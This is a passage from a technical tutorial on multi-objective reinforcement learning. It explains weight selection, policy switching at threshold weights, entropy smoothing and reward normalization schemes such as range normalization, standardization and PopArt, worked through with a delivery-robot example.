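2. Train a policy for each weight for a limited number of steps, continuing from the previous round's policy if there is one.
3. Measure the straight-line distances between neighbouring return vectors and add them up from one end of the front to the other.
4. Draw a smooth rising curve through these running totals and divide it by the final total, which gives an estimate of Φ.
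5. Average this estimate with the one from the previous round, giving the new one a share α.
6. Invert the result to get new weights, and return to step 2.

On the quarter circle with N = 4, the first round uses weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The distances between neighbouring points are 0.32, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.32, so the second point is 20.5% of the way along the front instead of 25%. If the designer joins the running totals with straight lines and sets α to 1, the next round moves the weight of 0.25 to 0.288, compared with the correct value of 0.293.

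Real training is noisier than this, so a smaller α keeps the weights from changing too much after one bad run. For α up to 0.5 and enough training in each round, Jiang and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the bound on the error by 1 − α/4 until the bound reaches a floor proportional to 1/N². The floor exists because a chain of N straight segments only approximates a curve. The algorithm works with standard training methods, and in experiments on simulated agents and a small language model it spaced the points more evenly than an even grid of weights did.

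The proof covers two objectives, and the researchers leave higher-dimensional fronts to future work. The method also cannot create points that no weight selects. If the robot must follow one of its four policies, choosing better weights can avoid training D seven times, but it cannot add a point between C and D.

### Distance along the front depends on the units

Correcting the weights removes one effect of scaling and brings in another. The distance between two return vectors is

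√( (change in V₁)² + (change in V₂)² )

For the robot, this adds squared parcels to squared kilowatt-hours. The result depends on the unit of energy, just as the weighted sum did:

| Step | Distance with energy in kWh | Distance with energy in Wh | Distance after range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30.1 | 2,000 | 0.54 |
| B to C | 20.2 | 3,000 | 0.45 |
| C to D | 11.2 | 5,000 | 0.53 |

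The widest gap is between A and B when energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, and between C and D when it is measured in watt-hours. The unit therefore determines which end of the front a designer would search for new policies to fill the widest gap. Range normalization, which here divides parcels by 60 and energy by 10 kWh, makes the three gaps almost equal. The distances then depend on which policies mark the ends of the range rather than on the unit.

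Rescaling can shift the seemingly neutral midpoint of a front. On the original quarter circle, both returns are at 71% of their maximum at the midpoint. If the first objective is multiplied by ten, the midpoint by arc length has the first return at 51% of its maximum and the second at 86%. With an even larger factor, the second objective would add almost nothing to the length, so even coverage would mean even steps in the first objective. The method of Jiang and colleagues therefore spares the designer from guessing how weights map to points, but the designer still has to decide what difference in parcels counts as the same distance as one kilowatt-hour.

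### Filling gaps with constraints

Engineers developed other remedies long before this one. Alfaris describes two in *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of them, the adaptive weighted-sum method, first applies range normalization and runs a coarse sweep. It then deletes near-duplicates, measures the gaps between the remaining points and assigns more new runs to longer gaps. Each new run maximizes a weighted sum under constraints that confine it to the region between the two points on either side of the gap. The process repeats until no gap exceeds a chosen length. The constraints also let the method find policies in a dent, such as the hypothetical policy E between B and C.

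Normal-boundary intersection, which Das and Dennis (1998), in *Normal-Boundary Intersection*, introduced a year after their analysis of weighted sums, does without weights on the objectives. With two objectives, it works as follows:

1. Find the best solution for each objective alone and draw a straight line between the two return vectors.
2. Place evenly spaced points on this line.
3. From each point, move outward at right angles to the line until nothing further is achievable.

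On the quarter circle, with five points including the ends, this gives gaps of 24.3, 20.7, 20.7 and 24.3 degrees, compared with 18.4, 26.6, 26.6 and 18.4 degrees for five evenly spaced weights. The method's gaps are still not perfectly even, because it spaces the points evenly along the straight line rather than the curve.

Das and Dennis prove that the method does not depend on the relative scales of the objectives. For this to hold, the designer has to calculate the direction of search from the two end points, so that the line and the direction stretch together. Multiplying the first objective by 10 then leads to the same policies as before. A direction set exactly perpendicular to the line would not have this property, because stretching one axis changes the angles.

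Alfaris compared the methods on a problem with a convex front, using 17 points for each. The variance of the gap lengths was over 1,000 times larger for the ordinary weighted sum than for normal-boundary intersection, and over 100 times larger than for the adaptive method. The weighted sum took 1.7 seconds, normal-boundary intersection 2.4 and the adaptive method 3.8. In each of four trials on a problem with a non-convex front, normal-boundary intersection returned one point that was not Pareto-optimal, which a designer has to filter out. This happens because the method finds points on the edge of what is achievable, and parts of that edge can be dominated. The adaptive method returned no such points, but took between 28 and 289 seconds, compared with 0.4 for the weighted sum.

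The main drawback of both methods for training agents is that they put constraints on the returns. Botros and colleagues point out that, in the adaptive method, the constrained problem can be harder to solve than the original weighted sum. A reinforcement learning algorithm that only maximizes one reward would need changes to handle such constraints.

### Sampling by regret

Botros and colleagues keep the ordinary weighted sum and judge a set of weights by how much a user could lose from it. If a user prefers weight w* but the only available policy was trained with w′, the regret is the best possible score at w* minus that policy's score at w*. They aim to choose K weights that minimize the largest regret, assuming each user gets the best policy in the set for their own weight.

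Finding the ideal set is difficult, so the algorithm builds a set greedily by repeatedly adding the weight that the current set serves worst. For the robot, it could start with A and D. The worst-served weight is w = 1/7, where A and D both score 4 but C scores 6.9, so it adds C. The worst-served weight is then w = 1/11, where A and C score 1.8 but B scores 2.7, so it adds B. This reduces the regret to zero at every weight, and the search has found all four policies without repeating any.

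This example assumes that the best scores are known. In a real search they are known only at the weights already tried, but a graph of the best score against the weights never curves downward, because it follows the highest of many straight lines. Botros and colleagues minimize costs, so their graph is upside down. They use its shape to bound the regret at untried weights. Their method works for any number of objectives, but it depends on the units, because regret is a difference in weighted sums, and changing a unit changes how heavily losses at one exchange rate count against losses at another.

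Low regret and even spacing are also different goals. If the front is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), its two end points together give zero regret at every weight, because one of them always attains the highest weighted sum. Those two policies are enough for a user who will state a weight and accept whatever maximizes the sum. A user who wants to see the options before choosing may well prefer a policy near the middle, but a regret-based search may not produce one, because adding it would not reduce regret.

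## Why a small change of weight can switch the policy

A designer has trained the delivery robot with w = 0.33 and energy in kilowatt-hours. It delivers 90 parcels a day for 7 kWh. To get a few more parcels, the designer raises the weight to 0.34 and retrains the robot. It now delivers 100 parcels for 12 kWh, which is 71% more energy for 11% more parcels. Every weight from 0.34 to 1 leads to this same policy.

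### Where the switches are

Two policies tie when the gain on one objective exactly offsets the loss on the other. If one policy delivers ΔP more parcels than another and uses ΔE more kilowatt-hours, they tie when w·ΔP = (1−w)·ΔE. Solving for w gives the switching weight:

w* = ΔE / (ΔP + ΔE)

| Switch | Extra parcels | Extra kWh | Switching weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 2 | 0.0625 |
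| B to C | 20 | 3 | 0.130 |
| C to D | 10 | 5 | 0.333 |

The formula gives a real switch only for neighbouring policies. For example, C beats both A and D at the weight where those two tie. Measuring energy in megajoules moves the three switching weights to 0.194, 0.351 and 0.643, but the jumps stay the same size. At the last switch, the robot's energy use still goes from 7 to 12 kWh.

A switching weight can also lie at the end of the range, when many policies tie on one objective and any weight on a second objective separates them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses a language model that Aggarwal and Welleck trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Long and short correct answers tie on this reward. Aggarwal and Welleck also subtracted 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which the answer missed a requested length, and the model learned to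 control its length. The penalty looks negligible only because it is measured per token. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3, almost a third of the reward for a correct answer.

### Why finite problems produce steps

With fixed returns, a policy's score w·V₁ + (1−w)·V₂ is a straight line when plotted against w. A process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, although 10 states with 4 actions each already allow about a million. The best score at each weight is given by the highest of these lines, so it is made up of a limited number of straight pieces. The best policy's returns stay the same along each piece and change only where two lines cross. A finer grid of weights locates these crossings more precisely but does not find policies with returns between those on either side.

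Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions. The actions earn (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of moving to the other state, and the discount factor is 0.5. Starting from the first state, three deterministic policies can be optimal, depending on the weights, with returns of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). The optimal policy changes when the weight on the first objective passes 0.167 and again when it passes 0.5. Equal weights, which a designer might pick as a neutral starting point, are therefore exactly at the second threshold. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the agent's return from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2).

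The policies on either side of that threshold differ in only one state, the first, as is usual for neighbouring corners of a front. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that optimal policies for similar weights often share some structure. Returns can still jump sharply, because one changed action can matter a great deal if the agent faces that choice repeatedly.

In a process with many states, the corners may be so close together that the front looks like a smooth curve and each switch hardly changes the returns. The robot's returns jump by large amounts because it has only four policies.

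### How the shape of the front determines the kind of change

Seoane and Solé (2013), in *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics*, classify the effects of changing a weight by comparing them with phase transitions. In a first-order transition, such as water boiling, a property of the material jumps at a certain temperature. In a second-order transition, the property changes continuously but its rate of change jumps. A heated magnet, for example, gradually loses its magnetization until it reaches zero at a definite temperature and stays there. The comparison has a mathematical basis because a physical system at constant temperature settles where its energy minus temperature times entropy is lowest, which is a weighted sum with temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

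Think of the straight line that touches the front at the winning point as a ruler, which tilts as the weight changes.

| Shape of the front | What the ruler does | How the returns change |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve bulging outward, with every slope from flat to vertical | Rolls along it | Smoothly |
| Dent | Bridges it, then tips over to the far side | Jump (first-order) |
| Straight stretch | Lies flat on it at one angle, then tips over | Jump (first-order), with every point on the stretch tied at the threshold |
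| Corner between curved stretches | Pivots on it for a range of angles | No jump, but a break in the rate of change on each side (second-order) |
| End of the front at a finite slope | Pivots on the end point | No jump, but a break in the rate of change (second-order) |

If randomized policies are allowed, the delivery robot's Pareto front consists entirely of corners and straight segments. As the weight changes, the best policy stays at one corner until all the policies on the adjoining segment tie, then switches to the corner at the other end. Without randomization, the front dips inward between the corners, but the robot still switches at the same weights.

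A second robot illustrates the last row. It can run at any speed, delivers 30·√x parcels on x kWh, and has a 9 kWh battery. Its best energy use is 225·(w/(1−w))² kWh, up to the battery's limit. This is 2.8 kWh at w = 0.10, 7.0 at 0.15 and 8.2 at 0.16. At w = 0.167 the robot uses the full 9 kWh, and higher weights don't change its behaviour. A designer who tested only weights above 0.167 would see the same plateau as with the first robot, but just below that threshold the second robot responds gradually.

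Straight stretches arise when two objectives trade off at a constant rate. Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks*, study networks that should have few links but short routes between points. In a star, one hub has a link to every other point, so any two of the others are two steps apart. Each added link shortens the route between one pair from two steps to one, and this stays true until every pair is linked. The best network links every pair if the penalty for a link is smaller than the penalty for the step it removes, and is the star if the penalty for a link is larger. The networks in between are optimal only when the two penalties are equal, in which case they all tie with the star and the fully linked network.

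Whether a small change of weight causes a jump depends on how the designer measures cost. In *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015), a network links points on a circle, and longer links cost more. With this cost, the Pareto front has a dent, which causes a jump at a weight of about 0.34. One end of the front also has a finite slope, which causes a second-order transition at about 0.59. Seoane and Solé conclude that the objectives, rather than the need for drastic changes in the network, determine which transitions occur. A designer can therefore create or remove a jump by redefining a reward.

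The same paper describes a model of language whose Pareto front is a straight line. The speaker's effort is lowest when one word names everything, and the listener's effort is lowest when every object has its own word. As the weight crosses a threshold, the best language jumps from one of these extremes to the other. More realistic languages, in which some words are ambiguous, are optimal only at that threshold.

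Rewards with a minimum requirement can also produce large jumps. One problem in *GraphAllocBench* gives no reward for an objective until production exceeds five units, so a plan that makes four units wastes resources. Agents that took the weights as an input sometimes chose such plans. *GraphAllocBench* attributes poor results on problems of this kind to the difficulty networks have in predicting large jumps from an input that varies smoothly.

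A solution inside a dent may be a local optimum, meaning that no small modification improves it. Seoane and Solé point out that a system that adjusts gradually can get stuck there after a better solution has appeared elsewhere, so it switches at a different weight when the weight rises than when it falls, an effect called hysteresis. A sweep in which each training run continues from the previous policy could also show hysteresis if training gets stuck in local optima. Running the sweep in both directions would reveal it.

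### Why the score looks normal at a jump

The weighted sum itself does not jump. These are the robot's results on either side of the last switch:

| w | Best score | Score of the runner-up | Parcels | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 24.04 | 23.84 | 90 | 7 |
| 0.33 | 25.01 | 24.96 | 90 | 7 |
| 0.34 | 26.08 | 25.98 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.35 | 27.20 | 26.95 | 100 | 12 |

The best score rises by about 1 in every row. The two policies have equal scores at the switching weight, so the best score does not jump there. Only its slope changes, from 97 to 112 points per unit of w. A designer who monitors the total reward will notice nothing unusual. The separate returns show an obvious jump, but only after the robot has switched policies.

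Xu proves a general version of this contrast. If no reward changes by more than some amount, the best achievable long-run values change by at most that amount divided by 1−γ, but the optimal policy has no such guarantee. Where two actions tie, Xu adds a tiny amount ε to the long-run value of one of them and works backwards to find rewards that produce the new values. These rewards differ from the original ones by at most ε(1+γ), yet they make the favoured action the only optimal one. Choosing between tied actions by coin toss does not prevent this jump, because the probability of choosing the favoured action still goes from one half to one as soon as the tie is broken.

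Near a switch, the second-best policy is also almost as good as the best. The gap between C and D is 15 points times the distance from the switching weight, or 0.05 points at w = 0.33. If the agent's estimate of the gap is off by 0.3 points, training could produce either policy at any weight from 0.313 to 0.353. Lu and colleagues explain unstable training this way, arguing that small errors in the estimated values can move the agent to a different corner, just as a small change of weight can.

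Xu looked for this sensitivity in a 72-billion-parameter multimodal language model trained on separate rewards for safety, human values and general tasks. Slightly changing the safety reward led to large differences on a range of safety and human-value benchmarks. The experiment is suggestive, but it compares one trained model with another, and two runs with identical rewards can also produce different results.

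### Smoothing the switch

A designer can prevent jumps by rewarding the agent for randomness. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The designer adds β times the entropy to the reward at each step. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty has the same effect if its reference policy chooses all actions equally often.

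Take again the single choice between one action that earns (1, 0) and another that earns (0, 1). If the agent picks the first with probability p, it maximizes

w·p + (1−w)·(1−p) + β·H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy, −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p). Setting the derivative to zero gives

p = σ((2w−1)/β), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Without the entropy term, p would be 0 at every weight below 0.5 and 1 at every weight above it. With it, p follows an S-shaped curve:

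| β | p at w = 0.49 | p at w = 0.51 | Largest loss of weighted reward at any w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.27 |

With a small β, the change is continuous but still steep. At β = 0.01, p covers three quarters of its range while the weight moves by 0.02. The curve's steepest slope is 1/(2β), and the loss in the last column is at most about 0.28β, so halving the slope roughly doubles the largest loss.

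Xu proves a similar limit for longer tasks. In any state, the probability of any group of actions changes by at most the largest change in reward divided by 2β(1−γ). For the single choice, where γ is effectively zero, this limit exactly matches the steepest slope of the curve. With γ = 0.99 the limit is 100 times larger, so a value of β that guarantees gradual changes in a short task may guarantee very little in a long one.

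Suppose the delivery robot chooses among its four policies each morning, with β = 1. Its average energy use rises from 9.4 to 9.6 kWh between w = 0.33 and w = 0.34, instead of from 7 to 12. The drawback is clearer away from the switch. At w = 0.2, where C is clearly best, the robot follows C on only 75% of days, B on 15% and D on 10%, and its average score falls from 12.4 to 11.9. Xu warns that the same spreading of probability in a language model can make outputs less decisive and leave some chance of flawed answers whose reward is nearly as high as that of good ones.

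A KL penalty also changes the weight at which the policy switches if the reference policy favors one action. If the reference policy picks the first of the two actions 90% of the time, the agent becomes indifferent at w = 0.39 when β = 0.1. When β = 1, no weight makes the agent indifferent. It picks the first action 77% of the time even at w = 0, where that action earns nothing.

Lu and colleagues show that many terms other than entropy also work. Any strongly concave function of the action probabilities, meaning one that curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, gives each set of positive weights a single best return vector. That vector varies continuously with the weights, and every point on the modified front is best for some weights. The negative sum of the squared probabilities is one such function, but entropy is easier to estimate from sampled actions. In their two-state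 example with β = 0.5, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the returns, excluding the bonus, from about (9.2, 5.2) to (9.7, 4.8). Without the bonus in the objective, the returns jump from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2).

They also trained networks that take the weights as an input. On the two-state example without an entropy term, the estimated returns fluctuated near the corners, and the network wrongly learned a gradual transition between two of them. With β = 0.1 most of the fluctuations disappeared, and with β = 0.5 the estimates were almost perfect, but the entropy term had noticeably changed the front itself.

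On four simulated walking and running bodies, their algorithm earned higher average weighted returns than three alternatives. Two of these could use only a few fixed values for each movement, so the third, which had continuous actions, is the fairer comparison. The new algorithm's results also varied much less between training runs than the third's. Some of the advantage may come from greater exploration, which entropy bonuses also encourage. When the researchers varied β for a one-legged hopper, larger values made learning faster and steadier up to a point, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped. They used 0.2 for the hopper and 0.005 for a humanoid. No single value works everywhere, because β has the same unit as the weighted reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, β must also be ten times larger to have the same effect.

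In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) instead constrain how much the network's behavior changes with the weights. During training, they measure the KL divergence between the network's action probabilities at two nearby sets of weights, then penalize the squared difference between that divergence and a constant times the distance between the weights. They want to keep the network from behaving identically at different weights, but the penalty also discourages abrupt changes. For a problem like the delivery robot's, this rules out the exact solution, in which the policy stays the same from w = 0.34 to 1 and changes completely between 0.33 and 0.34.

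## What each normalization scheme does and assumes

Designers often rescale objectives before weighting them, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are large. RDocumentation's *Multi-objective combinatorial optimization problems* recommends this to users of one optimization package. Most schemes replace each return Vᵢ with

(Vᵢ − aᵢ) / sᵢ

where aᵢ is a shift and sᵢ is a positive scale. The shift cannot change the winner if the designer applies it once to the whole return rather than at every step. The scale works like a change of unit and turns the weight wᵢ into wᵢ/sᵢ. If the delivery robot's designer divides parcels by s_P and energy by s_E, the exchange rate is

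(s_P / s_E) × (1−w)/w parcels per kWh

At equal weights, this rate is s_P/s_E. The robot follows D at rates below 2, C between 2 and 6.7, B between 6.7 and 15, and A above 15. The schemes differ in where they get the two scales.

### Dividing by a reference value

The simplest scheme divides each objective by a fixed reference value, such as a target, the best achievable value or last year's result, without shifting it. Equal weights then mean that 1% of one objective's reference value is worth as much as 1% of another's.

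Mausser, in *Normalization in Multi-Objective Optimization*, describes why a financial software company, Algorithmics, needed something of this kind. The variance of a portfolio's returns may be around 0.01 and its trading costs around 10,000. An investor who considers them equally important therefore needs a weight on variance that is a million times larger. One solution is to divide the investor's priority uᵢ by the objective's ideal value fᵢ*:

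wᵢ = uᵢ / fᵢ*

Mausser wants equally important, competing objectives to reach about the same percentage of their ideals. A weighted sum does not guarantee this. The robot's ideals are 100 parcels and 2 kWh, so equal weights give an exchange rate of 50 parcels per kWh and select policy A, which achieves the ideal for energy but only 40% of the ideal for parcels.

A company might instead use its present operation as the reference. If the robot now follows C, the scales are 90 parcels and 7 kWh, the rate is 12.9, and equal weights select B. Moving from C to B gives up 22% of the parcels but saves 43% of the energy. The answer also depends on what counts as zero. If the meter included 10 kWh a day for lighting the depot, C's total would be 17 kWh, the rate would drop to 5.3, and equal weights would select C, although no policy affects the lights.

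The scheme fails when the reference value is zero. Finding the ideal values requires a separate optimization for each objective, and Algorithmics needed answers within minutes, so Mausser considered using the objective values of the investor's current portfolio instead. This approach showed promise in tests, but an investor who holds nothing yet typically has objective values of zero. Algorithmics took the question to a workshop in Toronto in August 2006, which led to Grodzevich and Romanko's report *Normalization and Other Topics in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2006).

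In reinforcement learning, a trained agent's return can serve as the reference for scaling. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a reward from each expert's demonstrations and a policy that imitates the expert. They divide each reward by the absolute value of the return that the imitating policy earns on it, so this policy's scaled return is 1 or −1. They then learn the weights from a person's comparisons of examples of behaviour. Without the division, a single comparison of examples with very large rewards could rule out most of the possible weights.

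### Range normalization

Range normalization uses the worst value as the shift and the distance between worst and best as the scale:

(Vᵢ − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

The ideal point, also called the utopia point, combines the best value of each objective, and the nadir point combines the worst values that occur on the Pareto front. Once each objective is scaled between these two points, equal weights mean that going from worst to best on one objective is worth as much as doing so on another. A weight chosen with those two ends in mind is called a swing weight. Changing an objective's unit has no effect, and neither does adding a fixed amount to it, such as including the depot's lighting in the energy bill.

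The robot's policies range from 40 to 100 parcels and from 2 to 12 kWh:

| Policy | Parcels, normalized | Energy saving, normalized | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Equal weights select C, at an exchange rate of 60/10, or 6 parcels per kWh. The eleven evenly spaced weights now select B twice and A, C and D three times each. With energy in kilowatt-hours and no normalization, they selected A and B once each, C twice and D seven times, so the normalized sweep wastes fewer runs on D.

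*A Survey of Normalization Methods in Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (He, Ishibuchi and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar improvement on a test problem whose three objectives have different scales. A standard algorithm put many of its solutions near one corner of the front without normalization, but spread them over the whole front when normalization was added.

### How an option nobody wants changes the choice

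Suppose the manufacturer adds a turbo mode, policy E, that delivers 101 parcels for 42 kWh. This E replaces the earlier hypothetical E between B and C. It is on the Pareto front because no other policy delivers as many parcels, but few owners would use 30 kWh more than D does to deliver one extra parcel.

The ranges are now 40 to 101 parcels and 2 to 42 kWh. At equal weights, A scores 0.50, B 0.72, C 0.85, D 0.87 and E 0.50. E loses by a wide margin, but its presence switches the robot from C to D and raises its energy use from 7 to 12 kWh. The energy range has grown from 10 to 40 kWh, so the exchange rate falls from 6 to 1.5 parcels per kWh. Of the eleven weights, one selects A, one B, three C, five D and one E. To restore the old exchange rate, the designer would have to lower w from 0.5 to 0.20.

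C ranked above D until a new option reversed their order, although neither C nor D had changed. Decision researchers call this rank reversal. It cannot happen with a fixed exchange rate, because each policy's score then depends only on its own returns. In *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization*, Mukhametzyanov reports numerical experiments in which the ranking was too sensitive to the normalization method to support a choice.

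The 5 kWh between C and D costs the same whether or not a turbo mode exists, even if it looks small next to the energy E uses. An owner whose priorities haven't changed would get the same policy as before only by restating the weights for the new ranges, and people asked for weights tend to adjust them too little when ranges change.

Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the ranges in advance. If customers never order more than 120 parcels a day and the depot has an energy budget of 15 kWh, the ranges could be 0 to 120 and 0 to 15. Equal weights then give a rate of 8 and select B, with or without E. The weights also keep their meaning after a software update or a move to another town. The designer still has to justify the ends of the ranges, because a budget of 30 kWh would halve the rate and select C. Policies can also fall outside a fixed range. E's energy score would be −1.8, and if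 the software cut off scores at zero, an agent already using 15 kWh would have no reason to avoid using more.

*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normalizes the rewards in each recorded run using the lowest and highest values from runs with similar weights. If the robot's designer did this with energy, a perfect score would mean 2 kWh among runs that follow A or B, but 7 kWh among runs that follow C or D. The scale would then depend on the weights as well as the available policies.

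### Why the worst value is hard to find

A designer can find the best value of an objective by optimizing it alone. The nadir is harder to find because it depends on which policies are on the Pareto front. According to He and colleagues, there is no constructive way to find the exact nadir of a nonlinear problem without finding the entire front.

The common shortcut is a payoff table. The designer finds the best option for each objective separately, records that option's results on every objective, and takes the worst entry in each column. De Weck and Willcox teach this method in their MIT course. For the original robot, D is best for parcels and A is best for energy, so the table correctly gives 40 parcels and 12 kWh as the worst values.

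With two objectives, the payoff table can be wrong only if there are ties. Optimizing parcels alone might produce a policy that delivers 100 parcels for 15 kWh, even if another policy delivers 100 for less, because energy does not count in that run. With three objectives, the errors can be larger. Suppose three costs always add up to 1. The first cost can be minimized to 0 no matter how the other two split the total. If the optimizer returns an even split each time, the table gives 0.5 as the worst value of every cost, but each cost reaches 1 somewhere on the front.

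The table can also give the wrong range when there are no ties. Suppose three policies score (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5) and (5, 5, 10) for speed, energy saving and quietness. Each is the best on one objective, and the worst entry in every column is 5. If a fourth policy on the front scores (8, 8, 1), the true worst value for quietness is 1. The table then gives quietness a range of 5 points instead of 9, so each point of quietness counts 1.8 times as much as it should.

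Evolutionary algorithms usually estimate the nadir from the solutions they have found. This can make the range too wide, because a poor solution can set the nadir until the algorithm finds one that dominates it. Suppose a fully trained robot could deliver 101 parcels for 14 kWh, but a half-trained one needs 42 kWh. Equal weights select C with the correct range of 2 to 14 kWh, but D with the estimated range of 2 to 42 kWh. He et al. describe solutions of this kind, which are nearly the best on some objectives and very poor on others, as a serious source of inflated estimates.

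One remedy in their survey discards any value more than six standard deviations above the mean. An extreme value also increases the standard deviation, so none of n values can be more than √(n−1) standard deviations above the mean. The rule therefore cannot remove anything from a set of fewer than 38 solutions, which means it cannot remove E from the robot's five.

A bad estimate can also make later estimates worse, because it sends the search in the wrong direction. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, show this for searches in which a person specifies a target instead of weights, and the algorithm looks for solutions near the point on the front closest to the target. They tested one algorithm with and without normalization on four problems whose objectives had equal ranges, so normalizing with the true ranges would have made no difference.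 On three of the problems, normalization made the average error over 31 runs between 3.6 and 11 times larger. As the search narrowed, the algorithm took the best and worst values from an ever smaller part of the front, which moved the point that appeared closest to the target. On the fourth problem, the version with normalization did somewhat better.

Temporary errors in the estimated range may do little harm to an algorithm that tries to cover the whole front, if the final solutions are well spread. He et al. describe methods that start with the raw objectives and phase in normalization as the range estimates improve. But if an agent were trained on one weighted sum this way, its objective would change during training. At equal weights, the robot's exchange rate would start at 1 parcel per kWh, which favours D, and end at 6, which favours C.

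### Standardization

Standardization subtracts the mean of a sample of returns from each return and divides the result by the sample's standard deviation. It doesn't need best or worst values. With equal weights, a difference of one standard deviation in parcels counts as much as a difference of one standard deviation in energy.

In a sample with one day of each of the original four policies, the standard deviations are 22.9 parcels and 3.8 kWh. The exchange rate at equal weights is 6.1, almost the same as with range normalization, and C wins. Adding a day of E raises the standard deviation of energy to 14.7 kWh, lowers the rate to 1.6 and makes D win.

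Standardization is less sensitive than range normalization to rare extreme values. With 25 days of each original policy and one day of E, standardization gives a rate of 4.5 and C still wins. Range normalization would give a rate of 1.5 no matter how rarely the robot followed E. But the standardized result depends on how often each policy appears in the sample, which may only reflect what the engineers happened to test. It also depends on random variation. If traffic makes the number of parcels fluctuate from day to day, the standard deviation grows and each parcel counts for less.

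A sample of only two policies from the front shows how much information the scheme discards. The two always tie at equal weights, because each objective's scale is proportional to the difference between them on that objective. If the sample contains only D and E, one extra parcel is worth as much as 30 kWh, and w = 0.51 selects E. Range normalization gives the same result.

### Scales that change during training

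An agent just starting to learn has no sample of finished policies, so software often updates the mean and standard deviation as new rewards arrive. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced PopArt, a well-known method of this kind, to let one program learn many Atari games. An earlier program, DQN, limited every reward to between −1 and 1, which made eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* worth no more than eating a pellet.

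PopArt leaves the rewards alone and rescales the targets, which are the estimates of future reward that the network learns to predict. After each new target Y, it updates

μ ← (1−β)·μ + β·Y

ν ← (1−β)·ν + β·Y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

and trains the network to predict (Y−μ)/σ. The constant β determines how quickly old targets lose influence. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) uses β = 0.0003, at which a target loses half its influence after about 2,300 updates. The normalized target can never be larger than √((1−β)/β), or about 58 for this β, even if a reward is far larger than any before it.

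Changing μ or σ would normally shift all the network's predictions at once. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network in the opposite direction. If that layer multiplies its inputs by W and adds b, the new values are

W_new = (σ/σ_new)·W

b_new = (σ·b + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

PopArt keeps predictions in the original units exactly the same when the normalization changes. In tests on 57 Atari games, an agent with PopArt did at least as well as one trained on clipped rewards in 32 games, and in *Ms. Pac-Man* it learned to hunt ghosts. In *Time Pilot*, it went after a valuable mothership and scored fewer points in the long run than the agent with clipped rewards, which shot at anything that moved.

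With a single reward, PopArt affects how well the network learns but not which policy is best, because all actions share the same μ and σ. With several objectives, it can change which policy is best, depending on when the designer applies the weights. A network can predict each objective separately with its own μ and σ, much as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) kept separate statistics for each of a network's value outputs in its PopArt comparisons. The weights w keep their meaning if the designer converts the predictions back to parcels and kilowatt-hours before weighting them. Weighting the normalized predictions instead makes the effective weights wᵢ/σᵢ, which change as the agent learns.

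*GraphAllocBench* uses a moving range, with the best value equal to the highest reward the agent has earned so far. If a robot that has never delivered more than 50 parcels delivers 100, the scale doubles and every parcel counts half as much as before. *GraphAllocBench* acknowledges that this may make training unstable but reports that the agent eventually learns. The scale can only grow, and it stops changing once the agent stops exceeding its highest reward.

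Standard deviations can go up or down at any time. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, work out the consequences for a hybrid truck with six costs, including fuel, battery ageing and emissions. Their training method compares a group of simulated trips. If it standardized each cost within the group before weighting it, the effective weights would be

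w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / (w₁/s₁ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

where sᵢ is the spread of cost *i* in the group. If all the spreads differ, only weights that put everything on one cost remain unchanged. An effective weight can be too large or too small by a factor of up to the largest spread divided by the smallest, and the spreads depend on what the agent is currently doing.

This could remove the delivery robot's reason to improve. If the most recent days contain only C and D, or only A and B, the two tie at equal weights. An agent that compared only two neighbouring policies at a time would have no reason to move in either direction, wherever it was on the front.

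Rownak and colleagues avoid the distortion by weighting the costs first and standardizing the total, which divides every cost by the same number. When they reversed the order in a test, changing the weights had little effect on the truck's results. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also preserves the ratios between rewards, by dividing them all by the standard deviation of their sum. With a common scale, however, a reward with large numbers still dominates unless the designer has already chosen suitable units or weights. Rownak and colleagues first divide each cost by a fixed reference value for the truck. Developers of language models often standardize each reward separately within a group of responses instead, as in *MO-GRPO* (2025).

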